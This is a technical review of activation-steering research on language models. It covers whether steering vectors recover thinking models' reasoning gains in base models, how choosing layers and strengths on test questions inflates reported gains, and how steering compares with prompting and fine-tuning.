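Developers turn a base model into a thinking model by reinforcement learning or distillation. Researchers disagree about whether this training creates new skills or teaches the model to use skills it already had. One way to test this is to add steering vectors to the base model, without changing its weights, and measure how much of the thinking model's advantage they recover. In the best cases they recover most of it. But much of the gain comes from getting the base model to write out a proper solution, and one of the two main experiments needs the thinking model's help on every answer.

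### A base model guided by a thinking model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built hybrids in which a base model writes the text and a thinking model determines which vector to add and when. They prepared the vectors in four steps:

1. Run the thinking model on 12,102 exam questions from MMLU-Pro and average its activations over each sentence of its reasoning.
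2. Train an SAE on these averages with a tiny dictionary, of 5 to 25 items in the October 2025 preprint and 5 to 15 in the 2026 version. With so few items, each has to represent a broad kind of reasoning step. Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, named the kinds from examples, such as "Planning Next Steps" and "Expressing Uncertainty".
3. For each kind, take the 8,192 sentences that activate its item most and keep the 2,048 that the base model finds least probable. Use gradient descent to find a vector that makes those sentences more probable when added about 37% of the way through the base model.
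4. Train one more vector, the bias vector, on random samples of the thinking model's reasoning, to capture what they have in common.

When the hybrid solves a problem, the thinking model processes the text so far, and the SAE identifies the most active kind of reasoning step. The program adds the matching vector to the base model at several strengths, producing several candidates for the next token, and keeps the one to which the thinking model assigns the highest probability. In the preprint, the program steered the base model on 6.5% to 21.5% of the tokens in an average problem.

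### How much of the gap the hybrids recovered

The preprint covers five pairs of models. The unsteered base model and the hybrid had the same prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning. These are the results on MATH500:

| Base model | Thinking model | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 18% |
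| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |

The same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 59.4% in one comparison and 63.4% in the other, so differences of a few points between runs are normal here. They matter most when the gap between the base and thinking models is small. In the preprint's best result on GSM8K, the hybrid recovered 82% of the gap, scoring 94.4% against 92.6% for the base model and 94.8% for the thinking model. If the test had 500 questions, as the percentages suggest, the hybrid got nine more right than the base model, and the thinking model got eleven more.

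Venhoff and colleagues extended the experiment to nine pairs for the version published in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap when the thinking model was trained with reinforcement learning, but only about 11% when it was distilled. An earlier abstract for *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* classified five models as trained with reinforcement learning and four as distilled. The final text moves QwQ-32B, which gave the preprint's best result, to a mixed class.

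The preprint suggested that distillation, like reinforcement learning, might mainly teach a model when to use each kind of step. The 2026 version instead concludes that distillation changes how the model carries out the steps. This fits how the two kinds of training work. Reinforcement learning strengthens solutions the model has written itself, so it has to start from what the model can already do. Distillation trains the model on another model's text, which may contain steps it would hardly ever write itself.

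One pair of 32-billion-parameter models in the 2026 version gave these results:

| Test | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| MATH500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |

The prompt probably explains most of the difference between the 26-point gain on GSM8K and the preprint's gains of about two points for models of this size. The 2026 version prompted the base model and the hybrid with only "Q:" before the question and "A:" before the answer. With the preprint's step-by-step prompt, Qwen2.5-32B scored 92.6% without steering, 23 points above the 69.5% in the 2026 version. If the two base models are comparable, the step-by-step prompt alone would recover over 80% of the same gap. The MATH500 result is better evidence for steering because the base score is about the same under both prompts and the hybrid still gained 21 points.

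The 2026 version steers only about 5% to 12% of tokens. It also reports the best of three sets of vectors, which makes the hybrids look slightly better than a single attempt would.

### What the individual vectors add

The preprint tests the parts of the hybrid separately on MATH500, using the model pair with the strongest result. Its three controls all keep the bias vector. One uses only that vector, another replaces the other vectors with random ones, and the third keeps the trained vectors but chooses among them at random.

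| Condition | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, unsteered | 63.4% |
| Bias vector only | 76.8% |
| Bias vector and random vectors | 77.2% |
| Bias vector and trained vectors chosen at random | 77.8% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 86.4% |

The bias vector alone supplies 13.4 of the hybrid's 21 points. To find out what it does, Venhoff and colleagues had o4-mini compare 500 pairs of answers written with and without it. The unsteered model tended to write a short numbered list and go straight to the formulas. With the bias vector, it restated the problem, explained its approach and checked intermediate results. The team describes this mainly as a change of style and structure. A more detailed prompt might have a similar effect, but they did not test one.

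Using the right vectors at the right moments adds another 6.6 points over the best control, or 33 of 500 questions. That gap is too large to be luck, and it is the study's best evidence that the different kinds of step matter. But the random-vector control is weaker than it looks, because the random vectors had length one. If the trained vectors were much longer, the random ones would hardly have changed the model's activations, and this control would be nearly the same as using the bias vector alone.

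The most common steps in this hybrid were stating known equations, presenting conclusions, doing numerical calculations and planning what to do next, each accounting for 20% to 24% of the steered tokens. These are ordinary parts of a worked solution. The backtracking and self-doubt characteristic of thinking models' text contributed little.

### How much work the thinking model does

The experiment's main limit is that the hybrid uses the finished thinking model at every token. Running both models takes more compute than running the thinking model alone, and the hybrid usually scores lower. The experiment helps to explain what reasoning training changes, but it gives no way to elicit the same ability from a base model that has no trained counterpart. Even the bias vector, which needs no guidance once trained, is trained on the thinking model's text.

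The thinking model may also supply part of the solution, because its choices carry information. Venhoff and colleagues argue that 15 vectors hold too little information to produce answers to hundreds of different problems, which is true but leaves out those choices. A choice among six strengths can carry up to 2.6 bits, so the 98 steered tokens in an average MATH500 solution could carry about 250 bits, and specifying a whole number from 0 to 999 takes only 10. The real amount must be lower than 250 bits, because the thinking model can choose only among tokens that the steered base model proposes.

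The smaller models did better when the thinking model chose from more candidates. With fifty combinations of settings per steered token instead of six, the Llama-3.1-8B hybrid's score rose from 54.6% to 63.4% on GSM8K and from 22.4% to 29.6% on MATH500, where the unsteered model scored 27.8%. Some of the improvement may have come from the weaker steering strengths in the larger set, since the thinking model chose the weakest one for more than two thirds of the steered tokens.

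A second experiment suggests that a stronger model can help a base model a lot by writing only a few tokens. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) compares a small base model with a stronger reasoning model token by token. About 8% of the tokens account for most of the gap between them. These tend to come early in the answer, when the base model is choosing an approach and is least certain what to write. The resulting system has the reasoning model write those tokens and the base model write the rest. The 8% share is close to the share of tokens steered in the hybrids, so a fair test of the vectors would compare a hybrid with a base model whose thinking partner writes the same number of tokens itself.

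### Training the vectors by reinforcement learning

Sinii and colleagues trained one steering vector per layer on mathematics problems, using only a reward for correct answers and no thinking model.

For each problem, the steered model writes several solutions. Each gets a reward r of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not. The training then compares the reward with b, the average reward for that problem:

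a = r − b

Training adjusts the vectors to make a solution more probable when its a is positive and less probable when its a is negative. Suppose the model writes 16 solutions and four are correct. Then b is 0.25, so a is 0.75 for each correct solution and −0.25 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, b and every a are 0, and the problem has no effect on the vectors.

The table compares the vectors with LoRA and full fine-tuning, all trained by the same procedure. Each score averages eight solutions per problem, and each model was trained and tested on the same kind of problem.

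| Model | Test | Untrained | Vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7% | 65.3% | 69.4% | 70.4% |
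| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.8% | 22.1% | 24.3% | 27.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.5% | 50.8% | 50.4% | 52.4% |

The vectors beat full fine-tuning in one comparison, by seven points for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH. They tied it in another and fell 1.6 to 6.6 points short in the rest. Sinii and colleagues credit the lead to the vectors' small size, which limits overfitting, but they acknowledge trying only a narrow range of training settings. The lead probably reflects weak full fine-tuning more than an advantage of the vectors, and a better-tuned run might have removed it.

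Low untrained scores make the gains look larger than they are. The base models probably scored low partly because they had to put their answers in a box. For the instruction-tuned model, the problem is random sampling. *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a later paper by the same group, reports that this model scored 52.5% on MATH500 with greedy decoding and no vectors, slightly above the 50.8% it reached here with trained vectors. The prompts may differ, but random sampling clearly hurts this model, and training seems to make up for much of the loss.

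### One layer, and one word

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* repeats the training on a larger set of problems and adds runs with a vector at only one layer. The scores below are averages over six mathematics tests, including MATH500, AMC and two years of AIME. All the trained models used sampling, not greedy decoding.

| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, sampling | 11.7% | 14.3% |
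| Untrained, greedy decoding | 21.5% | 24.8% |
| Vector at the last layer only | 14.7% | 29.4% |
| Vector at the best single layer | 24.7% | 40.1% |
| Vectors at every layer | 25.8% | 42.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 26.4% | 43.8% |

With sampling, vectors at every layer score within a point of full fine-tuning in both models. Llama gains little from either method, 4.3 points from the vectors and 4.9 from full fine-tuning, measured from the untrained model with greedy decoding. Qwen gains far more, but with greedy decoding throughout, its full fine-tuning has a larger lead over the vectors, 46.0% to 42.6%.

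A single vector at the best layer recovers most of the gain from reasoning training, although that layer was chosen by test score, which slightly overstates the result. A vector at the last layer is the easiest to understand because it can only shift token probabilities. In Qwen, it mainly raises the probability that the solution begins with "To". Putting "To" at the end of the prompt, without the vector, raised the base model's average score by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the last-layer vector's gain.

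Vectors at every layer raise Qwen's score by 28.6 points. As a rough breakdown, switching the untrained model from sampling to greedy decoding accounts for 10.5 of those points and starting the solution with "To" accounts for another 10 or 11, which leaves seven or eight for everything else the vectors do. In Llama, the favoured opening is "Step" and the effect is weaker. With greedy decoding, adding "Step" to the prompt beat the last-layer vector, perhaps because the vector also acts on every later token.

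Vectors at earlier layers affect more than the opening of a response. In Qwen, the vector at the second-to-last layer works mostly through the final layer's feed-forward network. It favours words about the process, such as "calculations" in place of "solution", which may keep the model from ending too early. It also favours line breaks and the symbols that start comments in code. The best single layers for steering are near the middle of the network, and the team could not trace exactly how vectors there raise the score.

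### Do these vectors elicit or teach?

The reward calculation is one reason to think that trained vectors elicit ability the model already has. A problem affects the vectors only if the model solves it in some attempts and fails in others, so the first training steps can only strengthen what the model sometimes does already. But a small improvement can make new problems solvable some of the time, and those problems then affect later updates. After many steps, the model could reach solutions it would never have found at the start.

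The clearest test would be whether the steered model solves problems that the base model fails in, say, a thousand attempts, even with a good prompt. Neither group reports such a test. Average scores cannot replace it, because they also rise when a model goes from solving a problem occasionally to solving it every time.

Transfer between related models offers some further evidence. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* found that vectors trained in the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B gave its instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain from that version's own vectors. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 74%. The vectors must therefore rely on something the two models share, most likely from the base model's original training. Less of the gain carried over from the instruction-tuned model to the base model, only 38% for Qwen and 28% for Llama. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse.

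The hybrid experiment also leaves open whether a vector brings out a way of writing that the base model rarely uses or adds a new one. Its preprint describes the recovered score as coming "without any gradient updates". That is true of the weights, but every vector was trained by gradient descent on sentences from the thinking model to which the base model assigned low probability. Vectors trained in the same way recovered only about a tenth of the distilled models' lead, which suggests that both effects are limited.

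Vectors may also fall short of full fine-tuning partly because a fixed vector adds the same change whatever the input, while LoRA's change depends on the current activation. On GSM8K, LoRA closed about two thirds of the six-point gap between vectors and full fine-tuning for Llama-3.1-8B, and more than four fifths of a similar gap for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Some of the gap may therefore come from adjustments that a fixed vector cannot make, rather than from skills that the base model lacks.

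## How much of a reported gain comes from choosing the settings?

A steering experiment requires choosing which layer to edit, how strongly, at which tokens and with what prompt. If a researcher tries many combinations on the test questions and reports the best score, that score is partly luck, because the best-scoring setting tends to be one whose random errors happened to help. Many of the gains on maths tests are only one to four points, so this selection bias could account for a good part of them, depending on how each team chose its settings.

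### The best of 140 useless settings

Suppose a vector does nothing useful but disturbs the model enough to change 10% of its answers on a 500-question test. Each change is as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. With 50 changes, the net gain averages zero and has a standard deviation of √50, which is about 7 questions or 1.4 percentage points. A researcher then tries the vector at 28 layers and 5 strengths. If the 140 results were independent, the best would average about 2.6 standard deviations above zero, a gain of 3.7 points. On 500 new questions, the winning setting would gain nothing on average.

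Adding a vector at layer 14 changes many of the same answers as adding it at layer 15, so real settings are not independent. The 140 settings might behave like only ten independent ones. The table gives the expected gain, in points, from the best setting of this useless vector on three tests.

| Independent settings | AIME (30 questions) | MATH500 (500) | GSM8K (1,319) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
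| 10 | 9 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 140 | 15 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| 840 | 18 | 4.5 | 2.8 |

The last row is the same grid with two token positions and three prompts. The bias grows slowly with the size of the search, so trying just a few settings on the test questions already produces much of it. On GSM8K, the bias is about as large as many of the gains from fixed vectors. On AIME, Galichin and colleagues tried ten SAE features, and the best gained 13.4 points. If all ten features were useless, the best would still gain about nine points by chance.

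The bias is much smaller when some settings are truly better than others. If one layer is ten points better than all the others, the researcher will pick it despite the noise, and its measured score will be nearly right. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured this for vectors that change behaviours such as flattery and refusal in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, Raj tried more than 100 combinations of layer and strength on validation questions, then tested the chosen one on new questions. Across 109 chosen settings, steering raised the average probability of the intended answer by 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on the new ones.

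The changes in behaviour carried over to new questions more reliably than the limits on accuracy loss. Raj accepted a strength only if the model was very unlikely to lose more than a set number of points on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests. With a limit of one point, 24 settings passed. On new questions, 23 of them still changed the behaviour, but only 9 also stayed within the limit. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 passed both checks. Raj notes that some failures under the strict limit may reflect wide margins of error rather than real losses. A change of a point or two in accuracy is hard to measure reliably even with more than a thousand questions per test, and many maths steering papers report gains of that size.

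When the real vector's score is the best from many settings, a random-vector control reveals selection bias only if the random vector is tuned over the same settings. Li and colleagues did this for steering strength in *Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI). Even at its own best strength, a random vector barely improved TruthfulQA scores, so tuning the strength explains little of ITI's gain.

Random vectors can also shift a model's behavior on average. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used vectors for roles such as "Skeptic" to steer two models to agree less with users' opinions. In Qwen 3 32B, ten random vectors of the same size also reduced agreement on average. The role vectors' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond that average.

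### How the studies chose their settings

Li and colleagues describe in an appendix how they chose ITI's settings. They chose the number of heads, K, and the strength, α, by weighing several scores against each other on 81 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions. They then split all 817 questions in half, ranked the heads and computed the directions on one half, tested on the other, and swapped the two. No question therefore helped to choose the heads or directions used to answer it, but the 81 questions used to set K and α also count towards the final score. This leak is small, because even if tuning had inflated the score on those 81 by ten points, the overall score would have risen by only about one.

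Kelkar and colleagues report a similar leak. They split 300 questions into tuning and test halves, repeated this with different random splits, and fixed the steering strength at the value that most often performed best in tuning. The two halves of each split share no questions, but 18 to 22 of the 150 test questions in each split were also used to tune the strength in another split. They have not measured the effect of this overlap.

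The table compares the procedures of several studies.

| Study | Questions used to choose | Questions used to report | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inference-Time Intervention* | 81 from TruthfulQA, for K and α | All 817, including those 81 | Grid of K and α |
| Wu and colleagues | Half of the instructions | The other half | Strengths |
| *RealControlBench*, maths | 60 from MATH500 | 280 others from MATH500, then AMC and AIME | Layers and strengths |
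| Siu and colleagues | Validation set | Separate test set | Every second layer from 25% to 80% of depth, strengths −3 to 3 |
| Raj | 68 to 300 per behaviour | 68 to 300 others | All layers at two strengths, then 9 layers at 8 strengths |
| Kelkar and colleagues | 150 | 150, with 18 to 22 reused | 8 strengths |
| Hendel and colleagues | Separate words | Other words | Layers |
| Zhuang and colleagues | MATH500, for the stability cut-off | MATH500 | Cut-offs up to 0.9 |
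| Galichin and colleagues | MATH500 | MATH500, AIME and GPQA | 46 features, and strengths |
| *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, best single layer | Six maths tests | The same six | Each layer in turn |
| Højer and colleagues | Test questions | The same questions | Strengths from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, or −3 to 3 for Mistral |

Most of the studies that chose their settings and reported their results on the same questions are about reasoning, where the gains are small and the resulting bias matters most. Højer and colleagues, for example, plotted accuracy against steering strength on the test questions, and the highest point on such a curve is biased upwards.

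The scatter of Zhuang and colleagues' random controls can be used to estimate how much of the seven-point gain from their stability cut-off came from picking the best cut-off. The five control vectors' scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the cut-offs they tried had behaved like ten independent control vectors, the best would have beaten the average by about 3.5 points by chance, or half of the gain. This estimate is probably too high, because accuracy rose steadily as the cut-off increased to 0.8, and luck would not produce a steady rise.

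In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared different source texts for building a steering vector and reported the best score for each over a grid of layers and strengths. They warn that such scores may overstate what a preselected setting would achieve. They then repeated the comparison with settings chosen on validation questions, and the differences between source texts remained.

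The benchmarks use stricter rules for choosing settings. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) allows each method one strength, chosen on a separate calibration set, and keeps it for every later test. Siu and colleagues also reject any setting that changes the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary requests. This rules out settings that succeed on the target test by disrupting the model generally.

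### How far the score depends on the setting

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the usual way of setting steering strength as ad hoc tuning with brittle results. Zhuang and colleagues' experiments on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B show how much accuracy depends on the strength. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 with at most 1,024 tokens per answer. Negative strengths reduce reflection.

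| Strength | SEAL vector | Stable-point vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unsteered) | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| −20 | 25.8% | 25.4% |
| −50 | 34.8% | 36.4% |
| −100 | 42.6% | 49.6% |

Accuracy rises smoothly with strength, which is good evidence of a real effect, whereas Højer and colleagues' curve for GSM8K was jagged, as one would expect if noise played a larger part. But the advantage of the stable-point vector over SEAL appears almost entirely at −100, the strongest setting tried in this direction. Both vectors might do better at a stronger setting, and the gap between them could grow or disappear.

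The best value of one setting also depends on the others. When Li and colleagues shifted every attention head instead of 48 selected ones, the best strength fell from 20 to 5, and the score fell from 42.3% to 35.4%. Ye and colleagues steered three models towards targets such as refusing requests or using emoji, and found that the best way to read the activations depended on the source text. With vectors built from prompts alone, steering succeeded 48% of the time when they read the last token and 33% when they averaged over all tokens. When the source text also included an answer, the success rate was 25% for the last token and 43% for the average.

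*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) introduces a new way of building steering vectors and measures how much of the method's gain comes from tuning. On the AXBENCH concepts, scored from 0 to 2, the fully tuned method beat the strongest rival steering method by 0.28 to 0.32. Tuning for each concept, instead of using one shared configuration, added 0.14 to 0.19 to its score, or roughly half of that lead. The shared configuration still beat the rival steering methods on most tasks.

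On reasoning tasks, steering may improve scores only at some layers, as with the CoT vectors of Wu, Cai and colleagues.

### Choosing a layer without a full sweep

Testing every layer is expensive, and a smaller search also leaves less room for selection bias. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, rank the layers using only the activations that went into the steering vector. At each layer, they draw the line through the average activations of the two contrasting sets. They measure each example's position along the line, on a scale where one average is at −1 and the other at +1. Their score for the layer, which they take from earlier work by Braun and colleagues, is

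d' = 2 / s

where s is the typical spread of the examples around their own average. If s is 0.5, d' is 4 and the two sets barely overlap. If s is 2, d' is 1 and they overlap heavily. A high d' means that the direction separates the sets cleanly, and computing it takes no extra runs of the model.

Hundia and colleagues tested this on five behaviours, including flattery and making up facts, in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. A full search tried 5 strengths at each of 22 layers, or 110 steered runs per behaviour. They used 300 examples to build each vector, 50 to choose the settings and 50 to report the results.

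| Search | Steered runs | Median share of the best gain |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer from 10 to 31 | 110 | 100% |
| Three layers with the highest d' | 15 | 97% |
| One layer with the highest d' | 5 | 83% |

Compared with the full search, the median shortfall in accuracy was two points (one answer out of 50) with three layers and four points (two answers) with one. The method did worst on making up facts, where the three-layer search reached 76% in Gemma-2-9B and the full search reached 96%. When the vectors came from written answers instead of multiple-choice questions, three layers recovered a median of 90% to 100% of the best gain, depending on which tokens supplied the activations. The five behaviours don't include accuracy on maths or knowledge questions, where d' might work less well.

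*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes another test that takes little compute. At every layer, the test applies the matrix that normally converts the final activation into next-token scores, and measures how often the correct token scores highest. In Gemma-2-2B, steering at the layer where this happened most often worked as well as steering at the best layer, or nearly as well, for four of five families of concepts. For a 32-layer model, the test takes about a thirtieth of the compute of a search over layers. If the correct token scores highest less than 5% of the time at every layer, the paper advises against expecting a useful effect from a difference-in-means vector. Hundia and colleagues point out that the test needs a known one-token answer, which a behaviour such as flattery doesn't have.

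The layer with the best separation may not be the best one to steer. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) steered emotion in three multimodal models. The layer where a probe worked best ranged from 29% through the network to the very end, while the best layer for steering was always between 48% and 74%. In one model, the best layer for steering came nine layers after the best layer for the probe. This is a good reason to shortlist layers by d' and then test them, as Hundia and colleagues do in their three-layer search.

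Researchers can also use the training data to measure the effect of steering directly. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) adds each layer's vector while the model processes training transcripts, measures how much the output changes, and picks the five neighbouring layers with the largest total effect. It steers all five because the effect is spread over nearby layers.

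Fixing a rule for the settings in advance takes the least compute. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) steers three models at the layer nearest 75% of depth, always with a strength of 0.8. This can't inflate the score, but it may miss the layers where steering works.

### Does the best setting carry over?

In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) added steering vectors during fine-tuning and removed them before the test. Their gains therefore don't come from steering a finished model, but they still had to choose where to add the vector and how strong to make it. They placed it just past the middle layer and chose the strength once, using GSM8K training questions and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They then reused these settings on four models and four datasets.

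The settings worked for the three Qwen models, with a gain over ordinary fine-tuning in 11 of 12 cases. They failed for Llama-3.2-3B, where the average gain was 0.23 points. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the choice of layer. In their search, layers 10, 13 and 19 of the Llama model beat ordinary fine-tuning, but the rule had chosen layer 15. Because layer 15 lies between two layers that did well, its poor result may also be ordinary variation between training runs. Chen and colleagues found that a short search, with a quarter of the usual training and 500 held-back training questions, was enough to find the best layer for both model families without using the test set.

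Raj found the same difference between families, with the best layers between 35% and 52% of depth in two Llama models and Mistral-7B, but between 63% and 70% in Qwen2.5-7B. Within a model, the best layer changed little between behaviours. In Llama 2, for example, it was always layer 11, 12 or 13. A layer chosen for one task is therefore a reasonable starting point for other tasks in the same model, but not for a different model. The steering method matters too, since Siu and colleagues found little consistency between methods in the best layer or strength.

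A setting can also work on a new test of the same behaviour but lower scores on other tests. Raj applied the frozen settings for the behaviour of making up facts to 150 two-choice TruthfulQA questions, and scores moved in the intended direction in seven of eight cases. But on 64 GSM8K problems, the frozen settings for all the behaviours lowered accuracy by an average of 10 points, even though Raj had chosen them to limit losses on MMLU and the two other tests. With so few problems, only 14 of the 56 individual results were clear losses.

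Settings chosen on multiple-choice questions were less reliable when the models had to write full answers. A language model rated the written answers from 0 to 4 for made-up facts. The unsteered models averaged 1.86, and the steered models averaged about 2.08 whether Raj steered them towards making up facts or away from it. Some steered Llama-3.1-8B answers had not ended by the 4,096-token limit. That failure can't show up in multiple-choice questions, so a setting meant for GSM8K or MATH500 needs tuning on written solutions.

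## How does steering compare with prompting and fine-tuning?

Even with the layer and strength fairly tuned, comparing a steered model with an unsteered one doesn't show whether prompting or fine-tuning would have helped more. Studies of single methods have had mixed results. Inference-time intervention (ITI) scored lower than few-shot prompting on TruthfulQA, while vectors trained by reinforcement learning nearly matched full fine-tuning on mathematics. Since 2025, four teams have compared many methods on the same models. Prompting beat nearly every steering method at controlling what a text contains, but on mathematics problems the best steering method gained about two points and the prompt gained nothing.

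### Working a concept into a reply

AXBENCH, which provided the earlier comparison of ways to build a vector, also tests how well prompting and fine-tuning bring its 500 concepts into a model's replies. For each concept, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 72 responses that contain the concept, and added 72 ordinary responses from the model to be steered. Difference in means and the other contrastive methods used both sets, while fine-tuning used only the responses with the concept. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and the team placed it before the request.

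GPT-4o-mini then rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the request (r) and fluency (f). The score is the harmonic mean:

S = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

The score is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0, so a reply that leaves out the concept scores 0 even if it is otherwise good. A reply rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. The table gives average scores over two layers of each model.

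| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.68 | not run | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

Steering had a small advantage in this comparison because the team tuned its strength, trying 14 values for each concept on five requests and scoring the best one on five others. Prompting and fine-tuning had no strength to tune. Prompting still came first, but its lead depended on the model. On Gemma-2-2B, it tied with LoReFT and barely beat LoRA. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored about 50% higher than on the smaller model, presumably because the larger model follows instructions better, while the trained methods improved little or did worse.

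Wu and colleagues classify LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it is a trained form of steering, because it learns an edit to the activations and leaves the weights unchanged. It beat LoRA on both models. The methods that scored far lower take a direction from averages or from an SAE without training it to change the output.

A language model's ratings are a rough measure. Yang and colleagues describe a check in which five people rated 30 replies each. The raters' scores correlated at 0.57 with one another and 0.58 with the model's, so the model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

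### Better features and a vector that imitates a prompt

The SAE features may have done badly partly because of their labels. An automatic pipeline wrote the labels, and Wu and colleagues warn that it favours descriptions of single tokens over broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used human labels instead. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active, and matched the feature to the tag it predicted best. They kept up to 50 feature-tag pairs per forum and steered Gemma-2-9B towards each tag.

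On several forums, the SAE features scored about as well as LoRA, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not train LoRA on the new concepts. They used its AXBENCH score, which comes from other concepts. Their tags may also have been easier targets, since prompting scored higher on them than on AXBENCH's labels. They present tuning the strength for each feature as a change from AXBENCH, but Wu and colleagues had already tuned it for each concept.

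In another, more convincing comparison, they kept the original automatic labels and tested features selected by their method against random ones. The selected features steered better, so the choice of feature matters, not just its label. Prompting outperformed steering throughout, and they describe feature steering as "controlled damage" that makes a model less useful in production.

PSR, which Heyman and Vandeputte introduced in 2026, is designed to mimic the effect of a prompt. A prompt can affect some tokens far more than others, while a fixed vector pushes every token equally. PSR learns a direction for each concept and a gate that computes the steering strength for each token from that token's activation. Yang and colleagues compared a version of PSR that steers every layer of Gemma-2-9B with other methods on 50 concepts. The table shows changes from the unsteered model, on the same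 scale of 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Combined score gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSR, every layer | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| Prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| LoReFT | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| SAE feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

PSR beats prompting on AXBENCH's combined score because it expresses the concept more strongly, though its replies are less relevant. It also needs plenty of data. With 24 training examples per concept instead of 144, PSR scored 0.91 and prompting scored 1.06, though that run also sampled text differently. PSR's training uses the same written instruction as the prompting baseline, so anyone who can train PSR already has a prompt that does nearly as well.

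### Broad aims and exact wording

How well steering works depends on how specific the target is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark of 72 concepts about personality, sentiment and language, each at one of three levels of detail. In the sentiment group, a broad aim is to sound enthusiastic, a more specific one is to use celebratory emphasis, and the most specific is to include the word "hooray". Each concept has 70 pairs of responses to build the vector, 5 to set its strength and 30 to test it. GPT-4.1-mini rates the replies from 0 to 4 on the same three qualities as in AXBENCH.

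The table shows the published harmonic means, averaged over the three groups of concepts and three instruction-tuned models (Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B). RePS is a vector trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

| Method | Broad aim | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
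| Difference in means | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

Both vectors do about as well as a plain prompt on broad aims. Steered replies express the concept more strongly (2.97 for RePS and 2.78 for difference in means, against 2.57 for the prompt), but they lose that advantage by being less relevant or less fluent. Difference in means is barely better than no steering on exact wording. RePS, which is trained, does better but still scores less than half as much as the prompt. Adding three examples from the same 70 pairs used for the vectors puts the prompt ahead of both vectors at every level.

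### Side effects on knowledge and mathematics

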